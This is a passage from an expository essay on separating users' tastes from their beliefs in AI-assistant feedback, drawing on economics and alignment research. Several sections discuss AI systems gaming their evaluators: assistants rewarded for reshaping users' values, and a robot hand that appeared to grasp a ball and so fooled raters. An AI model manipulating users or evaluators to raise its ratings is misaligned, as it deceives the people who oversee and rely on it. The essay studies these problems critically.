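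Useful content can also produce fewer visits. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes users who visit more often when content is good but lose interest with heavy use, so their visits can become less frequent even if the content stays as good. A good answer from an assistant may also remove the need for another. A user with a tax question may not return until next year if the answer is correct, but may be back within the hour if it is confusing. Return visits are therefore more informative when the need recurs regardless of how good the last answer was, as in a programmer's daily work.

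### The same behavior from different goals

All of these methods assume something about what users' mistakes look like. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a goal combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, biases included. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't infer the goal, because for any goal, some planner would produce the same behavior. Allowing for mistakes therefore makes the problem much worse than it was with Ana and Ben.

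Three explanations fit every click of a user who reads long answers every night. The user may value long answers and choose sensibly, hate them and always pick what they like least, or want nothing and click by reflex.

The last two accounts are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler accounts doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Turning the sensible account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the goal and one for the planner, so the two programs are almost equally long. They also argue that the account with no goal has a shorter program than any realistic one, because a realistic account has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last argument is informal,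 and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language.

Opposite goals can lead to the same act even when people act sensibly on their beliefs. In one of their examples, a poker player with a very strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he has been playing so confidently. Her opponent could tell which goal she had if he knew how she reasoned, but he sees only the call.

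The argument matters because it applies to explanations that people take seriously, as well as to the implausible one that users hate everything they click on. The late-night reader may be giving in to an impulse, or they may enjoy the reading and feel needlessly guilty in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people must already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives.

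### Assuming particular mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already shown that a few assumptions of this kind can help a great deal in inferring what people want. It assumes that people may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the discounting. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

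In their main example, someone walking to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop and eats there instead. Suppose this person values the café at 10 and a donut at 6, and k is 1. When they set out, the donut shop is three steps away and the café five, so the donut counts for 1.5 and the café for about 1.7. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for its full 6, while the café, still two steps away, counts for only 3.3.

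The temptation can be inferred from the route, because someone who simply preferred donuts would have gone to a branch of the same shop closer to where they started. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and discounting, based on how well it predicts the whole route. A long detour to the café suggests that the person was avoiding the donut shop. But if a noodle shop in the area is closed, they may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

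In another case, the person eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A method that treats mistakes as random would infer that they prefer donuts. Evans and colleagues' method gives a 59% chance that they prefer the café, which is not much better than even, and the figure depends on how common the analyst thinks random mistakes are.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for such routes, and explanations based on temptation scored highest. But these people had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. Their agreement with the method also shows only that it relies on the assumptions people usually make about one another. Evans and colleagues therefore supply normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann argue are needed, and don't refute their argument.

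A log that records only which answers users opened omits the steps that led to those choices. An assistant could record more of those steps. For example, a user might ask for a short answer and then expand it, or set a midnight limit on long answers and then override it. Such sequences are better evidence of inner conflict than any number of separate clicks.

### Whose judgment counts

Even if a log showed that a user's choices at night conflict with their judgment in the morning, it would not show which of the two is what they really want. Kleinberg and colleagues assume without argument that the person's "actual" preferences are those of the reflective process.

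*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), which studies people whose preferences may change between gathering information and making a decision, suggests that whether to rely on their earlier or later preferences depends on why the preferences changed. The earlier ones seem the better guide if the person gave in to temptation, and the later ones if their circumstances changed, for example through illness or parenthood. A user might limit long answers in January and override the limit every night in April. The log could look the same whether they are giving in to temptation or have started a course that makes the reading worthwhile.

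People's reflective judgments also vary more than this view suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. In other research, the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values. So a survey the next morning might partly measure how the company phrased its questions.

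Letting the company decide which choices are mistakes is also dangerous, because once engineers classify a choice as a mistake, they have a reason to overrule it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine designed to serve people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from people it classified as irrational. It is safer to let users judge their own choices by setting limits and break reminders that they can remove at any time. This still favors the reflective process, because people tend to choose settings in calm moments. The case for calling a click a mistake is strongest when the user says so repeatedly, at different times of day, and accepts some inconvenience to avoid clicking again.

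## The view that preferences are formed during use

Users often have no existing preference on the point in question, unlike the late-night reader who regrets long answers in the morning, whose two conflicting wants both exist before anyone asks about them. Someone who asks an assistant for a cover letter may never have considered whether it should open with their experience or their enthusiasm, and decides only on seeing a draft. Psychologists say that such a person constructs a preference. If they are right, better methods of inference won't help with many questions, because there is no preference to infer until the assistant gives the user something to react to.

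### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed the evidence for this view in 1995. Much of it concerns preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how someone asks. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. One pair of bets was:

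| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Gamblers first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but set a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

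Someone who stands by both answers, preferring the safer bet but putting a higher price on the long shot, can lose money without playing either. A trader could sell them the long shot at its higher price, swap it for the safer bet, buy the safer bet back at its lower price, and start again.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They tested thirteen alternative explanations, and the reversals persisted. A later study by Slovic and others found that only 10% of reversals came from people who preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the other 90%, people's choices were consistent with each other but not with the prices they named, mostly because they overpriced the long shot. They probably did so because naming a price in dollars draws attention to the prize in dollars. When the prizes were things like restaurant dinners and movie passes, reversals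 fell from 41% to 24%.

Engineers who train assistants also ask people both to rate single answers, which resembles pricing a bet, and to pick the better of two answers, which resembles choosing between two bets. A preference model trained on ratings could therefore rank the same answers differently from one trained on the same people's choices, even if those people's tastes and beliefs stayed the same.

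Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Two teams of economists also eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders' consistency alone doesn't show whether they discovered what they had wanted all along or learned from the penalties to give matching answers.

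Inconsistent answers are ambiguous too, because some people have no preference even while they answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings with an assistant 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The greeting ratings probably contain no information about values, but the Kanye West ratings probably do, since a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers told the cases apart by judging the content, which a program given only the scores can't do.

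### Helping users find out what they want

If users often lack a preference, asking them more questions won't produce one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. They can't say what depth they want until someone explains that it affects which terrain they can walk on safely.

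The paper adapts a distinction from the economics of information to sort product features by what a shopper needs in order to form a preference:

- Search features, such as price and size, need only a question.
- Experience features need examples, because people know what they like when they see it.
- Credence features need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell, two fabrics, without one.

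The same feature can belong to different groups for different people. In a small study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models on simulated shoppers based on real customers' records of clothes, movies and books. Each shopper had a hidden target item but could judge products only by the features that the conversation had covered in the right way. After up to five turns, the model recommended five items and the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received every preference in advance. When it had to learn them through conversation, the shopper picked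 the target only 27.6% of the time, and no model exceeded 56% in any product category.

Newer models have since overtaken all five, so the pattern matters more than the scores. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but never explained technical features unprompted. Their descriptions of the examples were also incomplete, and GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers substituted full ones.

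This is good evidence that questions alone are not enough, but weaker evidence that people construct preferences. The target item fixed each simulated shopper's preferences from the start, so the conversation only revealed them. That makes the shopper more like Alice, who tried Uber to find out whether she liked it. The sweater study counted any stated preference as a success and did not check whether different examples would have led to a different preference.

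Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *DiscoverLLM*. One of their examples is a user who wants a personal essay in a "unique" tone but can't say more. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realizes that they want something revealing but restrained. Kim and colleagues trained assistants on simulated users of this kind and rewarded answers for each more specific want they brought out. In a writing study with 75 people, users of the resulting assistant were more satisfied and spent less time. For training, they assume that an assistant can bring out only wants that users are already disposed to have. They acknowledge that real users may start with no direction at all, which would give the assistant more influence over what those users come to want.

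A company could test for that influence by randomizing which draft users see first. Users who are discovering a taste they already had should tend to end up with the same kind of essay whichever draft they saw first. A lasting difference would suggest that the drafts had shaped their taste, although the same difference would appear if users settled for the first decent draft.

### When the assistant changes the values that judge it

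An assistant that helps to form preferences also helps to decide how users will rate it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this into a formal problem. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function R scores each action. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences:

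reward = R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

The action affects both the next situation and the person's next state of mind, θ. Different states of mind can score the same action differently, and the model has no rule for which score counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

A two-period version of the example of short and long answers can show this. As before, a short answer is worth 9 to the user in January and a long one 7. The assistant gives one answer a month and must use the same format in January and February. If January's answer is long, the user comes to enjoy reading sources, and the reading cost c falls from 3 to 0.5 from February on. If January's answer is short, c stays at 3.

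| Plan | By January's values | By each month's own values | By the values the user ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short in both months | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Long in both months | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 9.5 = 16.5 | 9.5 + 9.5 = 19 |

Short answers are better by the user's earlier values, and long answers are better by their later ones. The user's belief about accuracy is correct throughout, so more information wouldn't settle which length is better.

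The middle column depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Over n months, long answers score 7 + 9.5(n − 1) and short ones score 9n, so long answers win if n is more than 5. An assistant trained to maximize the sum of monthly satisfaction would then be rewarded for changing the user. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a change of values is permanent. If the new values allow a higher average reward, a long enough plan will always include the change.

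Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent this. For example, clickbait attracts people today but makes them trust the recommender less later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it.

The same arithmetic applies to worse changes than acquiring a taste for sources, which seems harmless. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who would score his first conspiracy video at −100 but, once converted, would score each later one at +100, so his total would become positive at the third video. They point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so it may be impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether a change is for the better.

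### Earlier values or later ones

Sticking to a person's initial values can keep them from revising those values, even though it seems to protect them from manipulation. If a therapy chatbot learns what a client approves of while the client still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. Sticking to initial values can also lead an assistant to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

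One reason to judge an assistant by a user's later values is that they are informed by more experience. RLHF resembles this approach, because people judge an answer after reading it. The danger is that the assistant gets credit for any change that makes people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Soothing her worries about health earns the assistant more approval than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

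Another option is to use the values a person would have developed without the assistant. Nobody can observe these directly, and relying on them would rule out help that is meant to change people, such as good teaching.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which an assistant should act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person could reach. In the two-month example, if doing nothing means keeping answers short, switching to long answers fails the test because it scores 14 under January's values, against 18 for doing nothing. If the default were long, switching to short would also fail, scoring 18 against 19 under the later values, so the company's default stays in place either way.

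Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may often permit only inaction, and conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They take some comfort in the fact that people manage to help friends whose values change, even without a theory of how to do it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies moral judgments that shift over time, suggests following changes that come from deliberation and perhaps ignoring other changes, but this requires knowing why a judgment changed.

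### Preferences about one's own preferences

Asking people how they want to change is more promising. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so much good cooking uses them. A recommender that never suggested mushrooms would respect this taste but leave the person stuck with it. Ashton and Franklin add that people also care how their tastes change. They may welcome a change that comes from practice but resent the same change if a company engineered it.

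They therefore suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would affect someone's preferences and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers. In the two-month example, the assistant could ask in January whether the user would like to become someone who enjoys reading sources. A yes would support the long plan, even though the user's current tastes favor the short one.

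This would settle some cases, but it requires a reliable forecast of how the user will change. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could set out to change people's preferences about their preferences, and so obtain their consent. And if Slovic is right, people asked what sort of person to become may well construct their answers on the spot, because the question is important, complex and unfamiliar.

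Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat preferences of this kind as limits on what an assistant may do. One limit, inner coherence, caps the conflict between a person's short-term wants and their deeper commitments. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how much the person would object to the whole course of events when looking back at the end. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' model, theirs tracks a person's beliefs separately from their preferences.

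Both limits have loopholes. The late-night reader's conflict would disappear if they stopped caring about sleep, and the user who ends up enjoying sources would endorse the long plan in retrospect even if the assistant had caused the change to raise its own ratings. Kanwal and Tran want separate limits on manipulation, and these would have to prevent most of it. They present their model as a sketch, and an assistant would still have to infer the user's beliefs and preferences from behavior and language, where the two are hard to tell apart.

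### Aiming at something other than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. A preference ranks A above B but leaves out the reason, so it is a poor guide to new situations. Someone may prefer blunt comments on a job application because they want to improve it, and gentle ones on a eulogy because they are grieving. An assistant that learned only "prefers blunt comments" would give blunt comments on the eulogy too.

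They also argue that people sometimes have no ranking even after careful thought. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to rank these options and yet not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding $100 to one option would make them prefer it. A standard preference model gives each option a score anyway, so it always implies a ranking or a tie.

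An assistant could aim for what a person would prefer with better information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution because it deals with false beliefs. But someone whose tastes drift, or who deliberately takes up a new way of life, may be no better informed afterward than before.

They propose holding assistants to the standards of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, inform hard choices without making them, and let the user's values grow without manipulating them. They point out that much RLHF already works similarly, because annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful rather than whether they personally want it. This describes paid annotation fairly, but it fits feedback logs less well, because a user who presses a thumbs-up has usually been given no standard to apply.

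Under the proposal, ratings are evidence about good assistance but don't define it. The problem of changing values remains, because someone still has to decide which ways of changing a person are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should set these standards collectively, and feedback logs can't replace that process.

### Wants that may already be settled

Defenders of stable preferences can reply that some wants are more settled than others. In the two-month example, the user's feelings about reading changed, but a right answer was always better than a wrong one. If an update makes short answers right 95% of the time instead of 90%, two months of them are worth 19 instead of 18, whether c is 3 or 0.5. This improvement passes even Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule, so an engineer can make it without deciding which of the user's values count.

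Some of the critics make similar concessions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people usually know how to weigh their values in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving math homework. Ghafouri and colleagues think that stable preferences probably lie behind many judgments where one answer is clearly better. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. A general wish for accurate answers would probably show all four, though none of these papers tests this directly. A preference for a warm tone or bullet points seems more likely to depend on what the user has just seen.

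A user can have a settled wish for accuracy without knowing how much they would give up for it. Someone with a frightening diagnosis may want the truth but not know how bluntly they want to hear the odds until they read them. Wanting accuracy also doesn't make a user's ratings a measure of it. The user who loved the tax advice in March wanted it to be right, but it was wrong.

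## Whether measured beliefs and randomized information can separate the two

Ana and Ben made all the same choices, but if asked what share of their questions are plain, Ana would say 80% and Ben 50%. Asking people what they believe is the most direct way to get evidence that their choices can't supply. The other main method is to give people accurate information and see what they do differently.

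### Asking for probabilities

Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that economists can't make progress in understanding decisions under uncertainty with choice data alone. They had usually inferred tastes from choices by assuming that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible, because a teenager who wonders how much a degree will raise their earnings faces the same problem as a labor economist, and labor economists disagree about the answer.

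Manski uses the ultimatum game as an illustration. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign that people value fairness, but a proposer who cares only about their own money may also offer half, depending on what they believe the other player will accept. Suppose the sum is $10 and a selfish proposer believes that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of all $10. Offering $4 would give them a 40% chance of $6, or $2.40 on average, while offering $5 would earn $2.50 on average, so they offer half. An equally selfish proposer who believes that the chance rises steadily from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $5 should offer only $2.50. Manski combines two kinds of taste with three kinds of belief, and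 four of the six proposers offer exactly half.

Since the early 1990s, more and more surveys have asked people for probabilities, such as their chance of losing their job. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, explain how the answers help with identification. Someone who saves little may be impatient, or may expect generous payments from Social Security, the US public pension. If a survey records the payments the person expects, an analyst needs fewer assumptions to tell these explanations apart.

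The same approach works for Ana and Ben. Their choices reveal only the product of probability and value, which is 8 for both when a plain question gets a short answer. Dividing by the probability each of them stated gives a value of 10 for Ana (8/0.8) and 16 for Ben (8/0.5).

This calculation turns any error in the stated probability into an error about tastes. If Ben thinks that 80% of his questions are plain, but says 50% because he hasn't given it much thought, the analyst will conclude that he values help with them at 16 instead of 10. Survey respondents often round their answers, and some say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. In an experiment in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), 47% of people were unsure of a probability they had just stated. When those people could give a range instead, it spanned 19 percentage points on average. Manski recommends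 allowing ranges for this reason. His later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, also describes research that casts doubt on whether people have well-formed expectations at all.

A survey of today's beliefs also doesn't show how people would respond to news. Koşar and O'Dea point out that unless a model specifies how people form their expectations, its predictions about a new policy will treat those expectations as fixed. An information experiment addresses this by changing people's beliefs.

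### Telling students what graduates earn

Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, combined the two methods. They surveyed New York University students in May and June 2010 and kept 488 of the 501 responses. They sorted college majors into four groups and treated dropping out as a fifth option. For each option, students estimated their chance of ending up with it, what they would earn, how they would rank in ability, and their prospects for work and marriage. The students also guessed what other people with each major earned. Then they saw the real figures and answered the questions about themselves again.

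Their guesses had often been far off. On average, they overestimated the earnings of 30-year-old women with economics or business degrees by 31%, and of men with those degrees by 17%. The average error regardless of direction was 49% for women and 43% for men. Seeing the real figures led students to change their answers about themselves:

| Option | Stated chance before | Change in chance (points) | Change in own expected earnings at 30 | Change in own ability rank (out of 100) |
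|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business | 30.4% | +1.2 | −12.1% | +6.3 |
| Engineering and computer science | 6.7% | +2.3 | −2.6% | +10.9 |
| Humanities and other social sciences | 42.6% | −3.9 | +2.7% | +2.9 |
| Natural sciences and math | 18.2% | +0.4 | −0.7% | +5.1 |
| Not graduating | 2.4% | +0.1 | +33.4% | +7.6 |

On average, students moved away from the humanities, even though they now expected to earn slightly more with a humanities degree and less with a business degree. This may be partly because the figures also changed what students thought of their own ability, especially in engineering. Information about one thing can change beliefs about another, and the researchers could see this only because they had asked about ability both times.

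Extreme answers were also less firm than they looked. The share of students who put their chance of an engineering degree at exactly 0% or 100% fell from 54% to 40% after they saw the figures.

To separate tastes from beliefs, Wiswall and Zafar compare each major with the humanities. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a student's chances of completing the two, and in simplified form:

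log odds = relative taste + effect of relative beliefs + other influences

Only a few minutes passed between a student's two sets of answers, so it is reasonable to assume that their tastes stayed the same. Subtracting the earlier equation from the later one therefore removes taste:

change in log odds = effect of changes in beliefs + change in other influences

If beliefs strongly affect plans, students who revised their beliefs more should also have revised their plans more. The researchers can estimate the strength of this relationship, use it to calculate how much of the original choice is due to beliefs, and call the rest taste.

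A single survey would greatly overstate how much expected earnings affect the choice of major, because students who like business also tend to expect high earnings from it, so their taste looks like a response to money. Before students saw the figures, those who expected 1% higher earnings in a major, relative to the humanities, had about 1.6% higher odds of choosing it. But when the same student's expected relative earnings rose by 1% after the student saw the figures, the odds rose by only about 0.15%, which was not statistically significant. The estimate rose to 0.28%, which was significant, after excluding cases in which students revised their expected earnings by more than $50,000.

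Wiswall and Zafar then estimated a fuller model that also includes ability, working hours, marriage and attitudes to risk. To show how much each part matters, they start with hypothetical students who find every option as attractive as the humanities, so that all the odds are 1. They then add students' real beliefs and tastes in turn.

| Compared with humanities | Beliefs about earnings | Beliefs about ability | Beliefs about hours and marriage | Tastes | Resulting odds |
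|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business | +0.040 | −0.027 | +0.013 | −0.266 | 0.76 |
| Engineering and computer science | +0.033 | −0.070 | +0.008 | −0.801 | 0.17 |
| Natural sciences and math | +0.022 | −0.030 | +0.007 | −0.555 | 0.44 |

Tastes have the largest effect in each row, but as in the study of British smokers, "taste" here means whatever the measured factors leave unexplained. It includes how much students enjoy the coursework, but also the difficulty of changing majors late in college and any beliefs the survey didn't cover. A student who avoids accounting because they wrongly believe that accountants work alone would count as disliking accounting. The study therefore probably overstates the role of taste itself.

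Its other weaknesses are less serious. The researchers measured students' plans, not the degrees they completed. All of the students had seen every figure by the end, so the main estimates compare answers before and after, with no uninformed group. But a separate group who answered twice without new information gave very similar earnings estimates both times, so repeating the questions probably had little effect. Seeing earnings figures may also have made students think more about money without changing what they believed. That effect should fade, but in a 2012 follow-up of 115 students, their expected earnings and majors were closer to the answers they gave after seeing the figures than to their original answers.

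### Surveys of shoppers, and shoppers who already know

Wiswall and Zafar needed 90 minutes of each student's time, but a company could add a short survey to the records it already has. Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012), in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, combined survey answers with purchase records from the same shoppers. Without the survey answers, their model suggested that shoppers were learning a great deal about brands, but including the answers greatly reduced the evidence for learning.

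The likely reason is that shoppers differ in what they like from the start. Someone who has always preferred a brand and buys it every week can look like someone who came to prefer it after trying it. This weakens the case for stable tastes and changing information, which relied on learning models fitted to purchases alone. But the survey doesn't fully separate tastes from beliefs either, because shoppers' answers may reflect what they learned about a brand before the survey.

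Another approach is to study people who already have the relevant information. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) examined purchases of headache remedies, for which the store brand is physically the same as the national brand but cheaper. The average shopper chose the national brand 26% of the time, and pharmacists chose it 9%. If pharmacists have the same tastes as everyone else, lack of information accounts for 17 of those 26 percentage points. Chefs chose national brands of staples such as salt and sugar 12 percentage points less often than similar people who weren't chefs. Across many more products, the researchers concluded that misinformation explains a sizable share of the extra people pay for brand-name health products, but much less of it for most food and drink.

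The method needs no experiment, but it depends on experts differing from other shoppers only in what they know. That is quite plausible for aspirin, since pharmacists want the same relief from a headache as anyone else, but less plausible for an AI assistant. A professional programmer may choose short answers because they can check code at a glance, while a beginner with the same beliefs about accuracy needs the explanation. It would then be a mistake to treat the programmer's choices as what the beginner would want if better informed.

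### Restoring 25 of 40 points

An assistant's maker could run an information experiment on its own users. Returning to the example of short and long answers, suppose that 70% of users chose short answers in January and only 30% do in April. In April, the company picks some users at random and shows them the verified accuracy of short answers, which is 90%. Among these users, 55% choose short answers. (All of the shares are invented.)

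| Group | Share choosing short answers |
|---|---|
| January, all users | 70% |
| April, not shown the accuracy figure | 30% |
| April, shown the accuracy figure | 55% |

The share fell by 40 points, and the information restored 25 of them, or 62.5%. Because the company chose at random who saw the figure, it can be confident that showing it caused the 25-point difference. But this does not establish either that changed beliefs explain 25 points of the fall or that changed tastes explain the other 15.

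Some of the remaining 15 points may come from disbelief. Take a user who, in both months, would subtract 2 points out of 10 for having to read a long answer. In January they thought short answers were right 90% of the time, so short answers scored 9 and long ones 8. After catching some mistakes, they lowered their estimate to 60%. When shown the company's figure, they move only halfway toward it, to 75%. Short answers now score 7.5, so this user stays with long ones, though their taste hasn't changed. They might also accept the figure as an average but doubt that it applies to their own questions. Similarly, when students in the college experiment had underestimated what graduates earn by 1%, they raised their own expected earnings by less than 0.1% on average.

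Other users may lack facts that the message didn't cover. They may think the mistakes in short answers are unusually serious, or that short answers rely on outdated sources. Some won't have read the message. If only 80% did, and it had no effect on the rest, its average effect on readers was 25/0.8, or about 31 points.

The users and their questions may also have changed. If many people ask about taxes in April, they may want more reliable answers than they did in January, even with the same tastes and beliefs about accuracy. Random assignment makes the two April groups comparable with each other, but not with the January users.

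The 25 points may also reflect more than restored trust. The message may have worked partly by drawing attention to accuracy, or by sounding like a recommendation to use short answers. It may also have corrected an underestimate of short answers that users already held in January. If the same message would have raised the share choosing short answers in January from 70% to 80%, the fall among informed users would be from 80% to 55%, which is 25 points instead of 15. To measure the change at fixed information, the company should therefore show the figure to a random group in both months.

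The company should also ask some users in each group how likely they think a short answer is to be right. If informed users who still choose long answers say 60%, they probably don't believe the message. If they say 90%, doubt about accuracy is unlikely to be the reason, and a change in taste becomes more plausible. The company would still need to ask how serious they think mistakes are and about anything else that might affect their choice, as Wiswall and Zafar asked about ability.

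### When the taste itself is vague

Information can't settle a choice if the user doesn't know how much reading bothers them. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between two insurance policies because they don't know how likely they are to fall ill (an imprecise belief) or how much risk they want to take (an imprecise taste).

Nielsen and Rigotti tested which of these matters more. In their main experiment, 639 people compared pairs of gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could say they preferred one gamble, ranked the two the same, or didn't know. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used them to predict what each person would choose from another pair of gambles, and based bonus payments on the prediction. They left "don't know" answers out of the prediction.

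Although 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, they said it in only about 3% of all comparisons. Among those who were sure of the probability, 36% said it at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. The first figure should have been much lower if imprecise beliefs were the main cause. When the researchers told new groups the exact probability, 37% still said it at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that imprecise tastes are the main cause, and that giving information to people with imprecise tastes would be a waste.

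The evidence against imprecise beliefs is good, but what remains may not all be taste. Some people may have known how much risk they wanted to take but found the comparison too much work. In a version with unknown amounts and deliberately awkward arithmetic, 76% said "don't know" at least once. Beliefs also seem to have played a small part. Among people who put the probability near one half, those who were unsure of it said "don't know" in 3% of comparisons, while those who had been told the probability and were sure of it did so in 2%.

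A feedback log usually has no "don't know" option. When Nielsen and Rigotti removed the options to say "don't know" and to rank gambles equally, people reversed 14% of the preferences they had stated when both were available. Some of the users who keep choosing long answers in April may also have no definite view about length. The company could add a "no preference" button and, when training the assistant, leave out the cases where users press it.

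### Modeling what evaluators believed

Information experiments change people's beliefs before they choose. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead propose correcting for beliefs after people have given feedback. They start with a known failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave the hand good ratings when it was only in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding the ball. If engineers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the rating as approval of grasping.

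In their model, people care about certain features of what the AI does. The rating depends on the features they think are present, while the real value to them depends on the features that are present:

rating = sum over features of (believed strength of the feature × value of the feature)

real value = sum over features of (actual strength of the feature × value of the feature)

If engineers know the believed strengths, they can work backward from the ratings to the values, then use those values to score what the AI really did. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 3 and a security hole at −5. Two programs both work and both have a hole, but the reviewer notices only one of the holes. They rate the program with the noticed hole −2 and the other 3. An engineer who knows what the reviewer noticed can infer that working code is worth 3 and that a hole lowers the rating by 5. The program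 rated 3 is therefore worth −2 to the reviewer.

The method fails if the reviewer never notices a hole. Any value for security holes, even a positive one, would then fit the ratings equally well, and an assistant trained on a positive value would learn to write insecure code. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features people believed they saw vary enough that weighted sums of them can reproduce every combination that could really occur. People don't have to judge every case correctly. In the example, the reviewer misjudged one program and the engineer still recovered the right values. Prior knowledge about people's values can sometimes make up for missing ratings.

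If the engineers knew that the user who loved incorrect tax advice in March thought it was correct, the method would treat the reaction as approval of correct advice. Meta's log entries don't record what the user thought. The theory separates tastes from beliefs by assuming that the engineers already know the beliefs. It also assumes that a person's values stay fixed.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that an approximate model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. To build one, they suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations as the list of features. The same model could be instructed to think like a typical human evaluator to simulate what people believe. They call this the most speculative part, because a model that imitates people's answers may not represent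 the world internally as people do. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

A single typical evaluator may also represent a varied group of users poorly. Dominitz and Manski (2005) found in *Measuring and Interpreting Expectations of Equity Returns* that people form expectations about the stock market in different ways, but that each person's way is stable. They propose treating the population as a mixture of types. An engineer could similarly simulate several types of evaluator and check each one by asking real users, when they rate an answer, how likely they think it is to be right.

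## What ratings and behavior logged from AI assistants measure

Asking users about their beliefs when they rate an answer would reach only those who rate, and most users rarely do. The rest of a feedback log is behavior, which engineers have to interpret.

### Who rates, and how often

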